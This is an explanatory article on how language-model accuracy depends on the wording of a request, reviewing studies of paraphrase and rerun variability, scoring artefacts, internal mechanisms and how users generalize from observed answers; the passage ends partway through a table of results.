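# How uneven AI performance across paraphrases misleads users about what AI can do

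## What does it mean for an AI's competence to depend on wording?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in response to a request, called a prompt. Two prompts are paraphrases if they differ in wording but have the same meaning and the same correct answer. Models sometimes get a request right in one wording and wrong in another, and researchers call the degree to which this happens prompt sensitivity. It matters to ordinary users because most of them find out what an AI can do by trying requests in only a few wordings.

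*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes two prompts that ask for the same job in different words. One asks for a blog post about the best way to get a good night's sleep and sets a minimum of 400 words. The other asks for a "blog-style article" on strategies for sleeping well and puts the 400-word minimum in a clause at the end. Anyone can check the result by counting words. In a hypothetical case, a model might return 430 words for the first prompt and 350 for the second.

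A user who saw only the first answer would believe that the model can write to a minimum length, not just that it can do so when the request is worded this way. The broader belief would be safe with a human writer, but here it leads the user to send off the second article without counting the words, when it is fifty words short. Good models still make this kind of mistake. GPT-5, the strongest model that Dong and colleagues tested, passed 95.9% of prompts with checkable rules like this one, and 90.4% when it also had to pass three rewordings of each.

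### Wordings, reruns and tasks

Dependence on wording is easy to confuse with randomness. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software around it normally picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, so the same prompt sent twice can produce two different answers. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a test in which Mesut Cicek and colleagues took more than 700 hypotheses from scientific papers and asked ChatGPT whether research had upheld them, ten times each, in identical words. In the 2025 round, ChatGPT answered correctly 80% of the time but was consistent on only about 73% of the statements. If the team had used ten different wordings, they would have seen similar inconsistency and might well have blamed the wordings.

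Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, removed most, though not quite all, of the randomness in models' answers by making each model always choose its most probable token. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), researchers reran several models this way on 6,596 wordings of 902 school-level maths problems from the GSM8K collection. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, although the runs differed only by small irregularities in the software that runs the models. Customers of a commercial service have even less control, and *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites earlier findings of variation even in hosted settings that people expected to be deterministic.

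Both teams ran one model, Qwen-3 8B, on GSM8K problems, which allows a rough comparison. Rerunning identical prompts changed 2.2% of its outcomes. In Faghih and colleagues' data, when two wordings of the same problem were picked at random, the model got one right and the other wrong about 11% of the time. The teams used different paraphrases, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a gap of that size is hard to explain by rerun variation alone.

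Performance also varies from task to task, which is the unevenness most people have heard of. AI systems fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at others that people find hard, a pattern usually called the "jagged frontier". Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, mention systems that miscount the letters in common words but can speak dozens of languages.

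Suppose, for example, that someone wants their car cleaned and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, report that well-known chatbots recommended walking because it was so close, overlooking that the car has to get there too. Rewording the question made no difference in *The Model Says Walk* (2026), which used six phrasings of a 100-metre version to test seven models that anyone can download. Six models favoured walking, the wrong answer, in all six phrasings, and the seventh favoured driving in all six.

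Wu and colleagues collected 1,145 questions with a trap of this sort, and the best of their twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. They kept the questions that made models fail, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in daily use. Models that fell into the trap could often supply the missing common sense once the researchers removed the planning problem around it. Removing the problem changes the question, so the result isn't about paraphrases, but it does show that a model can fail a task without lacking the relevant knowledge. To that extent, the distinction between "can't do this task" and "can't do it when asked like this" is less clear than it sounds.

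Most studies of how users react to uneven AI look at the jagged frontier, where performance varies from task to task. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 577 American adults watched an AI tool draw diagrams, with its errors falling either on the simple diagrams or on the complicated ones, and then bid money for the chance to use it. The phrasing of the request played no part in the errors, so applying the results to paraphrases is an inference that would need its own experiment. People have some sense of which of two tasks is harder, which gives them a reason to hesitate before extending their trust from one to the other, but two paraphrases look like the same task. Users might therefore extend their trust across wordings more readily than across tasks, which would make the problem worse than the task studies imply. On the other hand, a user who notices a bad answer can reword the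 request in seconds, which is much easier than finding another tool.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two hypothetical models are each tested on ten tasks, with each task worded in ten ways, for a total of 100 prompts per model. Model A solves eight of the tasks in every wording and the other two in none. Model B solves all ten tasks, but each in only eight of its ten wordings. Both models succeed on 80 prompts, so both have an accuracy of 80%, although A fails on particular tasks and B fails on particular wordings.

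Now suppose a user tries one cell and sees a success. With Model A, the task must be one of the eight that it always solves, so any new wording will also succeed. With Model B, seven of the task's nine remaining wordings succeed, so the chance of success with a new wording is 7/9, or about 78%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| New wording of the same task, after one success | 100% | 78% |
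| New wording of the same task, after one failure | 0% | 89% |
| A different task, after one success | 78% | 80% |
| Tasks solved in all ten wordings | 80% | 0% |
| Tasks solved in at least one wording | 80% | 100% |

Before the user tried anything, a random request had an 80% chance of succeeding with either model. After one success, the chance that a new wording of the same task also succeeds is 100% for Model A but only about 78% for Model B. The slight fall from 80% occurs because the grid has only ten wordings; with an unlimited number, the chance would stay at 80%. If three colleagues then each give Model B the task in a different new wording, the chance that all three succeed is 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7, or about 42%. After a failure, rewording the request never helps with Model A but works eight times in nine with Model B.

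The two models have the same average accuracy, so telling them apart requires a count over whole tasks, such as the share solved in every wording. Dong and colleagues propose one such measure, reliable@k, which covers k closely related prompts. A developer could replace Model A with Model B and report the same average accuracy, even though 16 of the 80 requests that used to work had stopped working.

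Real models fall somewhere between A and B. Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, GSM8K problems in the original wording and in about eight paraphrases each. It solved 94.0% of the problems in the original wording but only 70.0% in every wording, so it failed at least one paraphrase of about a quarter of the problems it had first solved. That resembles Model B, but their figures also suggest that after one success, the model would solve the next wording of the same problem roughly 95% of the time. Across all wordings it was right 89.7% of the time, and its results on two random wordings of a problem differed about 8% of the time. In half of those cases, or about 4% of all pairs, the first answer is right and the second is wrong. Dividing 4% by 89.7% gives a failure rate of between 4% and 5% after a success.

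Both numbers are correct, but the 95% applies to one more request, while the 70% covers everyone who might ever ask and can only fall as testers add wordings. Faulty paraphrases may also have caused some of the failures. The team's automatic check for equal meaning agreed with human judges on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they examined, so a few rewordings may have asked something slightly different. With a stricter check, GPT-4.1's usual result across paraphrases still differed from its original result on 2.0% of problems, down from 3.1%.

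Average accuracy can also stay steady while many individual answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) covers four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions did not detectably change any system's accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. The answers that became wrong were offset by others that became right. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to suspect that the answer on a given slide might depend on how someone worded the question.

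### What users believe and what it costs

A user's mental model of an AI is their beliefs about where it succeeds and where it fails. "It can do this task" is a crude mental model, and in the grid it is accurate for Model A and wrong for Model B. A mistaken mental model can lead people to misuse the AI. Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer, or giving it a job, where it is wrong or worse than the alternative. Underreliance is the reverse error. For example, a user of Model B might see one failure, decide the model can't do the task, and do the work by hand when another wording would probably have worked.

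Calibration is the agreement between confidence, whether the user's own or stated by the AI, and the actual rate of being correct. A user who feels certain after one success is well calibrated with Model A but 22 points overconfident with Model B. Calibration on average is not very useful, though. A user who expects an 80% chance of success from Model A on every request is right overall but wrong about each task, because Model A's success rate on any given task is either 100% or 0%.

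Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, works out what it costs to know the average without knowing the map. This is economic theory and contains no measurements. Gans lays all possible requests along a line and scatters points on it at random where the AI has the right answer. A reworded request is then simply a nearby place on the line, so the theory does not separate wordings from tasks. Between two known points, a and b, the AI has to interpolate, and its expected squared error at a request x is

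(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two of them. It averages L/6 over a gap of length L, so wide gaps have larger average errors. More requests also fall in wide gaps, because those gaps take up more of the line. Gans compares this to a bridge with one span of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but somebody crossing spends 80% of the walk on the longer one, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres over the whole walk. When the known points fall at random, the gap containing a user's request is on average twice as long as the average gap, so the expected error is twice what an evaluator would calculate from the average gap.

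A user who can't see the gaps must decide whether to use the AI at all based on that doubled error. A user who can see them can use the AI only where the gaps are narrow, do the rest another way, and benefit even when using it blindly would do more harm than good. Gans calls this second user calibrated, a stricter use of the term than usual because the user must know how reliable the AI is on the specific request. Gans expects people without that knowledge to delegate where the model is unreliable and hold back where it is reliable, so the same person relies on it both too much and too little.

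The argument that uneven performance across wordings harms people depends on five claims: performance varies with wording, users see only a small sample of it, they generalize wrongly from that sample, they then rely on the AI wrongly, and this causes harm. Researchers can establish the first claim by testing models alone, but studying how people generalize requires experiments on people. Some of these experiments estimate a "human generalization function", the rule by which seeing one answer changes a person's belief about the next. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that human intuitions about how AI behaviour carries over from task to task are "dramatically off the mark", but this is not an experimental result, and it concerns changes of task rather than wording.

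The chain can also break at any point. A person who always pastes in the same template never tries the wording that fails. Another may trust the AI far too much but still read the output before using it. Suppose a new wording fails 22% of the time, as with Model B after one success, the user misses half of the wrong answers, and one in ten of those missed causes harm. Then about one request in ninety ends in harm. Apart from the 22%, these numbers are invented, and different ones would give a very different result, so the later links need measuring as much as the first. Few experiments appear to follow the whole chain by showing people a model that is uneven across paraphrases and recording what they then trust it with, so the case mostly has to combine results about models with results about people.

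## How much does wording still change what a model gets right, and why?

The best-studied part of the argument is that performance varies with wording, and early studies found large effects. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites two of them. Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone could change a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points on some tests. Mizrahi and colleagues, in a study of 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test instances, found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models ranked highest.

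Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, studied ordinary language rather than formatting. They wrote 550 prompts by hand that differed in one respect at a time, such as tense or choice of synonym, and tested them on five models. OPT 30b, a 2022 model, classified film reviews as positive or negative with 80.8% accuracy when the prompts called the text a "review" and 64.3% when they called it a "commentary". Changing "may" to "might" lowered its accuracy by 16 points.

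They also tested whether wordings work better when they are short, use common or unambiguous words, or are more predictable to the model. None of these properties explained the results in general, and rare synonyms and complicated sentences often beat plain ones, so writing simply would not have protected a user from uneven performance.

### Rigid scoring

Leidinger and colleagues based those accuracy figures on how probable a few permitted words, such as "yes" and "no", were as the next word, rather than on answers the models wrote out. They counted the most probable permitted word as the answer, even where the model would have written something else. In those cases, a new wording could change the recorded answer just by changing which permitted word was most probable.

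Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity came from this shortcut and from scoring programs that accept an answer in only one form. They tested seven models on six benchmarks (standard collections of test questions), with 12 templates for each benchmark. A template is the text around a question, so the question itself stayed the same while the instruction, the labels on the options (letters or numbers) and the request for an answer varied. Hua and colleagues scored the results in the older ways where they could, and also had a second language model judge whether each response was right, given the question and the correct answer.

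On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the older scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the models also became much steadier. On the MATH benchmark, where the ordinary scoring program could already recognize two forms of the same expression, the templates made little difference under either method. This points to rigid scoring as the problem, rather than scoring by program in general.

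This is stronger evidence about averages than about single questions. Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was only 52%, though with 50 questions it could be off by more than ten points.

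For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every one. Hua and colleagues offer this as evidence that templates hardly matter, but for the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others.

This measure of instability is strict, because a question counts as unstable if even one of the 12 templates gives a different result from the rest. The statistic for agreement across templates implies that two templates picked at random gave different results on at most 9% of the questions overall, and at most 16% on GPQA Diamond. The 9% is close to the 8% implied by Faghih and colleagues' figures for GPT-4.1 on school maths.

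Accuracy can hold steady because changes in opposite directions offset each other, as they did with the pathology questions. On ARC-Challenge, 14% of the sampled questions were unstable. Imagine a test of 1,000 questions where 860 never change and the other 140 behave like coin flips under each new template. The standard deviation of the accuracy is then

√(140 × ½ × ½) / 1,000 ≈ 0.006,

which is about what Hua and colleagues measured for Gemma-2. Someone who wants to rank models can therefore stop worrying about templates, at least on tests like this one, but someone with a single question can't. Sadrieh's finding that wording matters differently for each example fits this picture.

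### Judges that depend on wording

The proposed fix relies on a language model as the judge, so its verdicts might also depend on wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items, each under two instructions that asked for the same decision, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They ran each instruction twice to measure how often a judge's verdicts matched when the prompt was identical. The effect of rewording is the difference between that rate and the rate at which verdicts matched across the two wordings. Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same rating for a summary's coherence 99.8% of the time when the prompt was identical and 79.2% of the time when the wording changed, a drop of about 21 points.

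| Cost of rewording, in percentage points of agreement | Average judge | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Kimi K3 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 33.2 |
| Say whether a statement is correct | 5.7 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Pick the better of two responses | 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 7.2 |

The averages leave out judges whose answers changed on more than 10% of identical prompts, because an already erratic judge has little agreement left to lose. Several judges also come from the same company and may share weaknesses. After Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for that, only the drops in agreement for coherence and correctness clearly exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful. The drop for coherence is especially large partly because a five-point scale leaves more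 room for disagreement. When they reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", it shrank from 18.1 points to 7.4.

Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 are among the newest models in this literature, and both did far better than the old and small Llama 3 8B. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the steadiest of the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks. The newer models' results are encouraging, but Bellibatlu and colleagues decline to call them a trend, because the models also differ in size, family and training. The models were also picking labels from a short list, so we can infer little from their results about how steadily they would answer a user's own question.

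*JudgeSense* also shows how easily a test can make a model look sensitive to wording when it isn't. Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier version in which one template reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so a judge that understood both instructions perfectly would have looked unstable.

In Yagubyan (2026), *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI models acted as judges and compared each pair of responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its majority verdict for that pair, although only the order of the two responses changed. Switching to an equivalent prompt template changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. But the template test used only ten questions, with 20 trials per template, and Yagubyan had chosen responses of similar quality. When a judge is close to 50–50, its majority verdict can change by chance.

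None of this makes the old, very large figures credible. The judge's task in Hua and colleagues' study was easier because it involved comparing a response with a known correct answer. Its instructions stayed the same across templates, and its judgments closely matched those of human checkers. The judge may still have affected the small differences that remained. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 0.020 when Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers.

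The form of the answer may also matter more than the phrasing of the request. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) found this when it asked recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to pick out the words a speaker had stressed. But even the best model did slightly worse than a simple rule based on the word itself, so the models had little ability that a bad wording could reduce.

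### Ten prompts at once

Hua and colleagues reworded only the text around a question, but real users reword the request itself and often change it slightly. Dong and colleagues built a benchmark called IFEval++ to cover both rewordings and slight changes of a request. It starts from 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a word limit or a reply in a particular file format. Strict scoring is fair here because the task is to follow the rule.

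A language model then wrote nine "cousin prompts" for each original, which have a similar intent, though not all of them are paraphrases. Three of the nine rephrase the original. Three add a harmless condition, such as requiring the article about sleep to be in plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The other three change the rule or the task a little, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", and the scoring changes to match. An automatic checker removed faulty prompts, and it caught more than 99% of the errors that Dong and colleagues planted to test it.

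Their measure, reliable@k, gives credit only when a model succeeds on all k prompts in a group. If the responses are y₁ to yₖ, and passed(y) is 1 for a response that follows the rules and 0 for one that doesn't, the score for the group is

reliable@k = 1 if passed(y₁) + … + passed(yₖ) = k, and 0 otherwise.

The final score is the average over all groups. At k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts, and at k = 10 it covers each original and its nine variants.

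All 46 models scored lower at k = 10. GPT-5 lost the smallest share of its original score, 18.3%, falling from 95.9% to 78.4%. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. Models with higher original scores did not always have smaller drops. Among the open models, Gemma 3 27B ranked seventeenth on the original prompts but seventh on reliable@10.

Some of GPT-5's 18% drop comes from requiring ten successes, so the drop doesn't show that a changed prompt makes it 18% less accurate. Suppose GPT-5 passed each prompt with a probability of 95.9%, independently of the others. It would then pass all ten only 0.959¹⁰ = 65.8% of the time, even with no cousin harder than the original. If it instead failed either all ten prompts in a group or none, it would pass all ten 95.9% of the time. The actual figure, 78.4%, lies between the two, so GPT-5's failures do cluster, and the whole drop is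 compatible with cousin prompts being no harder on average than the originals.

The rephrasings alone give a cleaner answer about wording:

| GPT-5 must pass the original and… | One cousin | Three cousins |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasings | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| Prompts with an added condition | 93.0% | 86.5% |
| Prompts with a changed rule or task | 93.7% | 88.7% |

GPT-5 passed the original wording in 95.9% of groups, and both the original and one rephrasing in 93.3%. Its accuracy on the rephrasing was therefore between 93.3% and 97.4%. It would reach the upper limit only by passing the rephrasing in every group where it failed the original. Rephrasing can therefore have lowered its accuracy by at most 2.6 points on average. When it passed the original, it also passed the rephrasing about 97% of the time. It failed at least one of three rephrasings in about 6% of the groups where it had passed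 the original. The same calculation gives 21% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from late 2023.

For simple, checkable instructions, the better models have become much less sensitive to rewording that keeps the meaning, but a user who has seen one success still can't count on the next. Other changes that look just as minor can cause more failures. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues found that raising a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many prompts fail.

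### The same prompt twice

Models' answers also vary between reruns on questions without a single right answer, such as requests for security advice. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 270 such requests from real conversations and sent each one ten times, unchanged, to five models at their default settings. They compared all 45 pairs of each model's answers to a request, using a program that estimates whether the statements in one answer follow from those in the other. They counted a model as consistent on a request if the average score was above 0.5. By that measure, Llama 4 was consistent on 97.4% of requests, GPT 5.5 on 97.0%, Gemini 3.1 on 94.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 92.2% and Qwen 3 on 89.6%.

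The threshold is lenient, since a request can pass with several contradictory pairs among its 45. Good answers could also contradict each other. Asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude Opus 4.7 answered once that it guarantees encryption and confirms the site's domain, and another time that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality. Consistency did not indicate quality either. Llama 4 was the most consistent model but also the worst, giving good advice on only 47% of the requests, compared with 98% for GPT 5.5.

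These percentages measure agreement between pieces of advice, not success at a task, so they aren't comparable with reliable@k. But they show that strong models' output still varies between reruns under ordinary settings.

A model can also answer each of two wordings consistently but give a different answer to each. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that were given two slightly different prompts asking them to pick and rank 20 genes from the same experimental data. For some models the two lists were nearly identical, but for others they had very few genes in common, even where each prompt produced almost the same list every time. In those cases, rerunning the same prompt would have reassured a user without revealing that the list depended on the wording.

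### What happens inside the model

Since length, word frequency and similar features don't predict which wordings work, several teams have looked at what the models compute. A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises it through a series of layers. If the early layers dealt with words and the later ones with meaning, paraphrases would end up with nearly the same vectors, but that assumption may be wrong.

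Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether models group sentences by meaning or by shared words. They used sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a sentence that shares most of the original's words but means something else. An example would be: "The dog chased the cat", "The cat fled with the dog in pursuit" and "The cat chased the dog". A layer of the model passes if it represents the original and the paraphrase as more similar to each other than either is to the third sentence. Layers throughout the models often failed, grouping the sentences by shared words. Later layers did better, particularly in models trained to follow instructions, but still made errors. Even models built to compare meanings had trouble when only an attribute or a relation changed, such as who did what to whom.

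This makes it easier to see how a paraphrase could change a model's behaviour. But Rizwan and colleagues measured distances between vectors, not whether models answered paraphrased questions correctly, and a model might encode the wording and still get the answer right.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, connect the distance between vectors to the output. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors for two wordings of a question, and let π(y | h) be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, y. For small differences, the change in the log of this probability is roughly the gradient (how steeply the log probability changes as the vector moves) multiplied by the difference between the vectors:

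log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀).

A product of this kind can't be larger than the lengths of its two parts multiplied together, a rule known as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So, to the same approximation,

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

If the right-hand side is close to zero, the model must give the correct token almost the same probability under both wordings. For example, if the gradient has length 0.05 and the vectors are 2 apart, the right-hand side is 0.1, and one probability can be at most about 1.1 times the other. If the vectors are 70 apart, the right-hand side is 3.5, and the ratio could be as high as 33.

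In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which pulled pictures of the same kind of object together for much of its depth. In their view, language models lack this clustering and so have to learn each wording separately.

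The mathematics doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a high limit allows two wordings to produce different outputs but doesn't make them do so, and the approximation is meant for small distances. The comparison with the image network is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1, which keeps them within a distance of 2 of each other. The language vectors ended up 70 apart, so they can't have been scaled the same way, and some of the growth may just reflect longer vectors.

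Their experiments add some support. Within each family of models, those with a higher average limit also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. When Liu and Chu forced the vectors for two wordings to be equal at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell, as would be expected. Typing errors moved the vectors further than stray spaces and punctuation did, and replacing up to three words with synonyms moved them least. All of the models had four billion parameters or fewer, which is very small by current standards.

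Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied 50 open models, some much larger, and broke each output into contributions from combinations of words. They do this by hiding words and seeing how the model's score for the correct answer, v, changes. For the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner, the contribution of the pair is

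I(green, hand) = v(both words) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither).

This is what the two words contribute together beyond what each contributes alone. Larger combinations work the same way. In one example, the question was which of four animals does not lay eggs, and changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The contribution of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", the combination that contains the correct answer, fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

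When a template changed the answer, about half of the important contributions switched between helping and hurting. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of them either switched, more than doubled, or fell by more than half. If these contributions reflect how the model reaches its answer, two matching answers are weaker evidence of stability than they appear. But the contributions may not reflect this, because they add up to the output for any function, so their adding up doesn't prove that the model reasons in these units.

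Sensitivity was lower in models that were larger, were trained on instructions and dialogues, or used all of their parameters for every token. It was also lower when the prompt included a worked example, and the first example helped more than later ones. All four factors mainly steadied the contributions of small groups of words, while those of large groups stayed unstable. Qin and colleagues mostly varied formatting, but found the same pattern when they paraphrased and reordered instructions.

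Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about causes in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They changed the inner workings of a model, and prompts that had failed then worked. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy at giving opposites of words could vary fourfold depending on the prompt. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between the tokens of a prompt, produced outputs that in effect described the task. For opposites, these outputs translated into words like "opposite" and "reverse". On average, prompts that gave instructions and prompts that gave only examples shared 73% of these heads.

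The heads were more active in prompts that succeeded. Yang and colleagues then took failed prompts and replaced the heads' activity with an amplified version of their average activity in successful prompts. This repaired some of the failures. When a wording activates the heads too weakly, the model can answer with something else it associates with the subject. Asked who makes the Bluesmobile, the model sometimes answered *The Blues Brothers*, the film the car appears in, although it could retrieve the right answer, Dodge. Adding examples to a prompt made the heads more active in most of the tasks, which may partly explain why examples reduced sensitivity in Qin and colleagues' experiments.

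In related work on two small Qwen models, Dong and colleagues found that a simple statistical test on a model's internal state, taken before it wrote anything, could help predict whether it would follow a prompt. Given one prompt the model would follow and one it wouldn't, the test ranked them correctly about 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking them by the model's stated confidence was correct at most 55% of the time.

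Yang and colleagues mainly tested very simple tasks, such as naming a capital city or giving a word's plural, so their explanation may cover only part of what goes wrong in a long request. Where it applies, a failed prompt is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it can produce the answer once the right components are active enough.

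## How do people predict the next answer from the ones they have seen?

After one success with the hypothetical Model B, which solves each task in eight wordings out of ten, a user should expect a new wording to work about 78% of the time. Finding out what real users expect requires studying people rather than testing models. The main study is *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), which introduced the idea of the human generalization function and estimated it from people's reactions to pairs of questions. The questions in each pair were usually quite different, so the study applies only indirectly to paraphrases.

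### Performance on the questions people hand over

An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same questions. Let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(x) be the weight of question x in the test. The model's score is

Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x)).

Outside a benchmark, people choose which questions to give a model, and they choose partly by what they have seen it do. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x | f), the share of question x among those people hand to model f:

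Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)).

A model can now score badly even if it knows a great deal, because people may hand it the wrong questions.

In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. One can do nothing else. The other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. The calculus model is at least as good on every question, so it can't score lower on any fixed test. But suppose a user correctly concludes that the arithmetic model can do only arithmetic, wrongly concludes that the calculus model can do all of maths, and asks each model only what they think it can answer. With 100 questions of each kind (a number added here for illustration), the arithmetic model is asked 100 questions and gets them all right. The calculus model is asked 300 and gets 200 right, or 67%.

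The calculus model has a lower average than the arithmetic model, but it has given twice as many correct answers. If each wrong answer cancels out α right ones, the arithmetic model is worth 100 to the user and the calculus model is worth 200 − 100α. The user is therefore worse off with the calculus model only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good (α > 1).

Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal is possible for any such pair of models, as long as the better one gets something wrong and the worse one gets something right. The proof uses hypothetical people who give the better model only a question it fails and the worse model only a question it can answer, so the better model scores 0 and the worse one scores 1. Real people don't behave like that, and the proof doesn't show how often reversals happen or how large they are, which depends on how people generalize.

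### What changes people's minds

Vafa and colleagues surveyed paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had done on a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and ranged from law and medicine to logic puzzles. Each person judged 15 pairs of questions, which implies about 1,200 people before the final round.

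In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most answers changed nobody's estimate. This is often sensible, since a correct answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. To avoid filling the survey with such pairs, the team ran it in seven stages. After each stage, they trained a program to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs and used more of those pairs in the next. In a final round, at least eight people judged each of 492 pairs, and the majority decided whether the pair counted as a change. The full dataset has 18,972 judgments, with each of the 492 majority verdicts counted as one.

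The program was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which the team trained further on the survey responses. It received the two questions and whether the model had answered the first correctly, and it estimated the probability that a person's belief about the second would change. Vafa and colleagues measured its success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the program gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen pair of questions that changed people's beliefs than to a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

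BERT reached 0.81. A simple formula that used only whether the first answer was correct reached 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. GPT-4 reached 0.64, but it was given only ten examples in its prompt, whereas BERT was trained on 18,480, so this is not a fair comparison of the two models.

The 0.81 is probably too high for ordinary pairs. Two-thirds of the final pairs came from the 1% that the selection program rated most likely to change beliefs, and the rest from the 1% it rated least likely. Telling these extremes apart is easier than ranking the pairs in between. Still, people's reactions follow a pattern that a program can learn from the text of the questions. The improvement from 0.60 to 0.69 also fits the idea that people generalize more within a task than between tasks. Paraphrases are about as similar as two questions can be, so people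 probably generalize readily from one to the other, though the survey wasn't designed to test this.

Mistakes changed beliefs more often than successes did. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to predict how people would react to 10,000 random pairs of questions, once as if the first answer had been right and once as if it had been wrong. The average predicted probability of a change in belief was 0.32 after a right answer and 0.46 after a wrong one. Both figures may be too high because pairs that changed beliefs were overrepresented in the training data, but beliefs also changed more often after mistakes in the survey responses.

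A perfectly rational person could also change their belief more after an AI's error than after a success, so this imbalance need not be unfairness towards AI. Suppose someone expects a model to be right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen it get seven out of ten answers right. One more success would raise their estimate to eight out of eleven, or 73%, while an error would lower it to seven out of eleven, or 64%. The error moves the belief about twice as much because it was less expected.

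### Why GPT-4 came both first and last

Vafa and colleagues then asked how well people's beliefs would match what eight models could really do. Let y be 1 if the model gets the second question right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let b be the person's belief, between 0 and 1, that it will get it right. The score for one pair is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

The score is the person's belief that the model will answer correctly if it does, and their doubt multiplied by α if it doesn't. The weight α sets how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. With a belief of 80%, for example, a right answer scores 0.8 and a wrong answer scores 0.2α. The team averaged the scores and divided by the highest average the model could have got, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

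Each value of α corresponds to a different level of caution. Handing over a question brings an expected gain of b and an expected loss of α(1 − b), so it is worth doing when b is at least

α / (1 + α).

If wrong and right answers matter equally, α is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If a wrong answer matters 99 times as much, the threshold is 99%. These are the scores for five of the eight models:

| Weighted accuracy at a threshold of… | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
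|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
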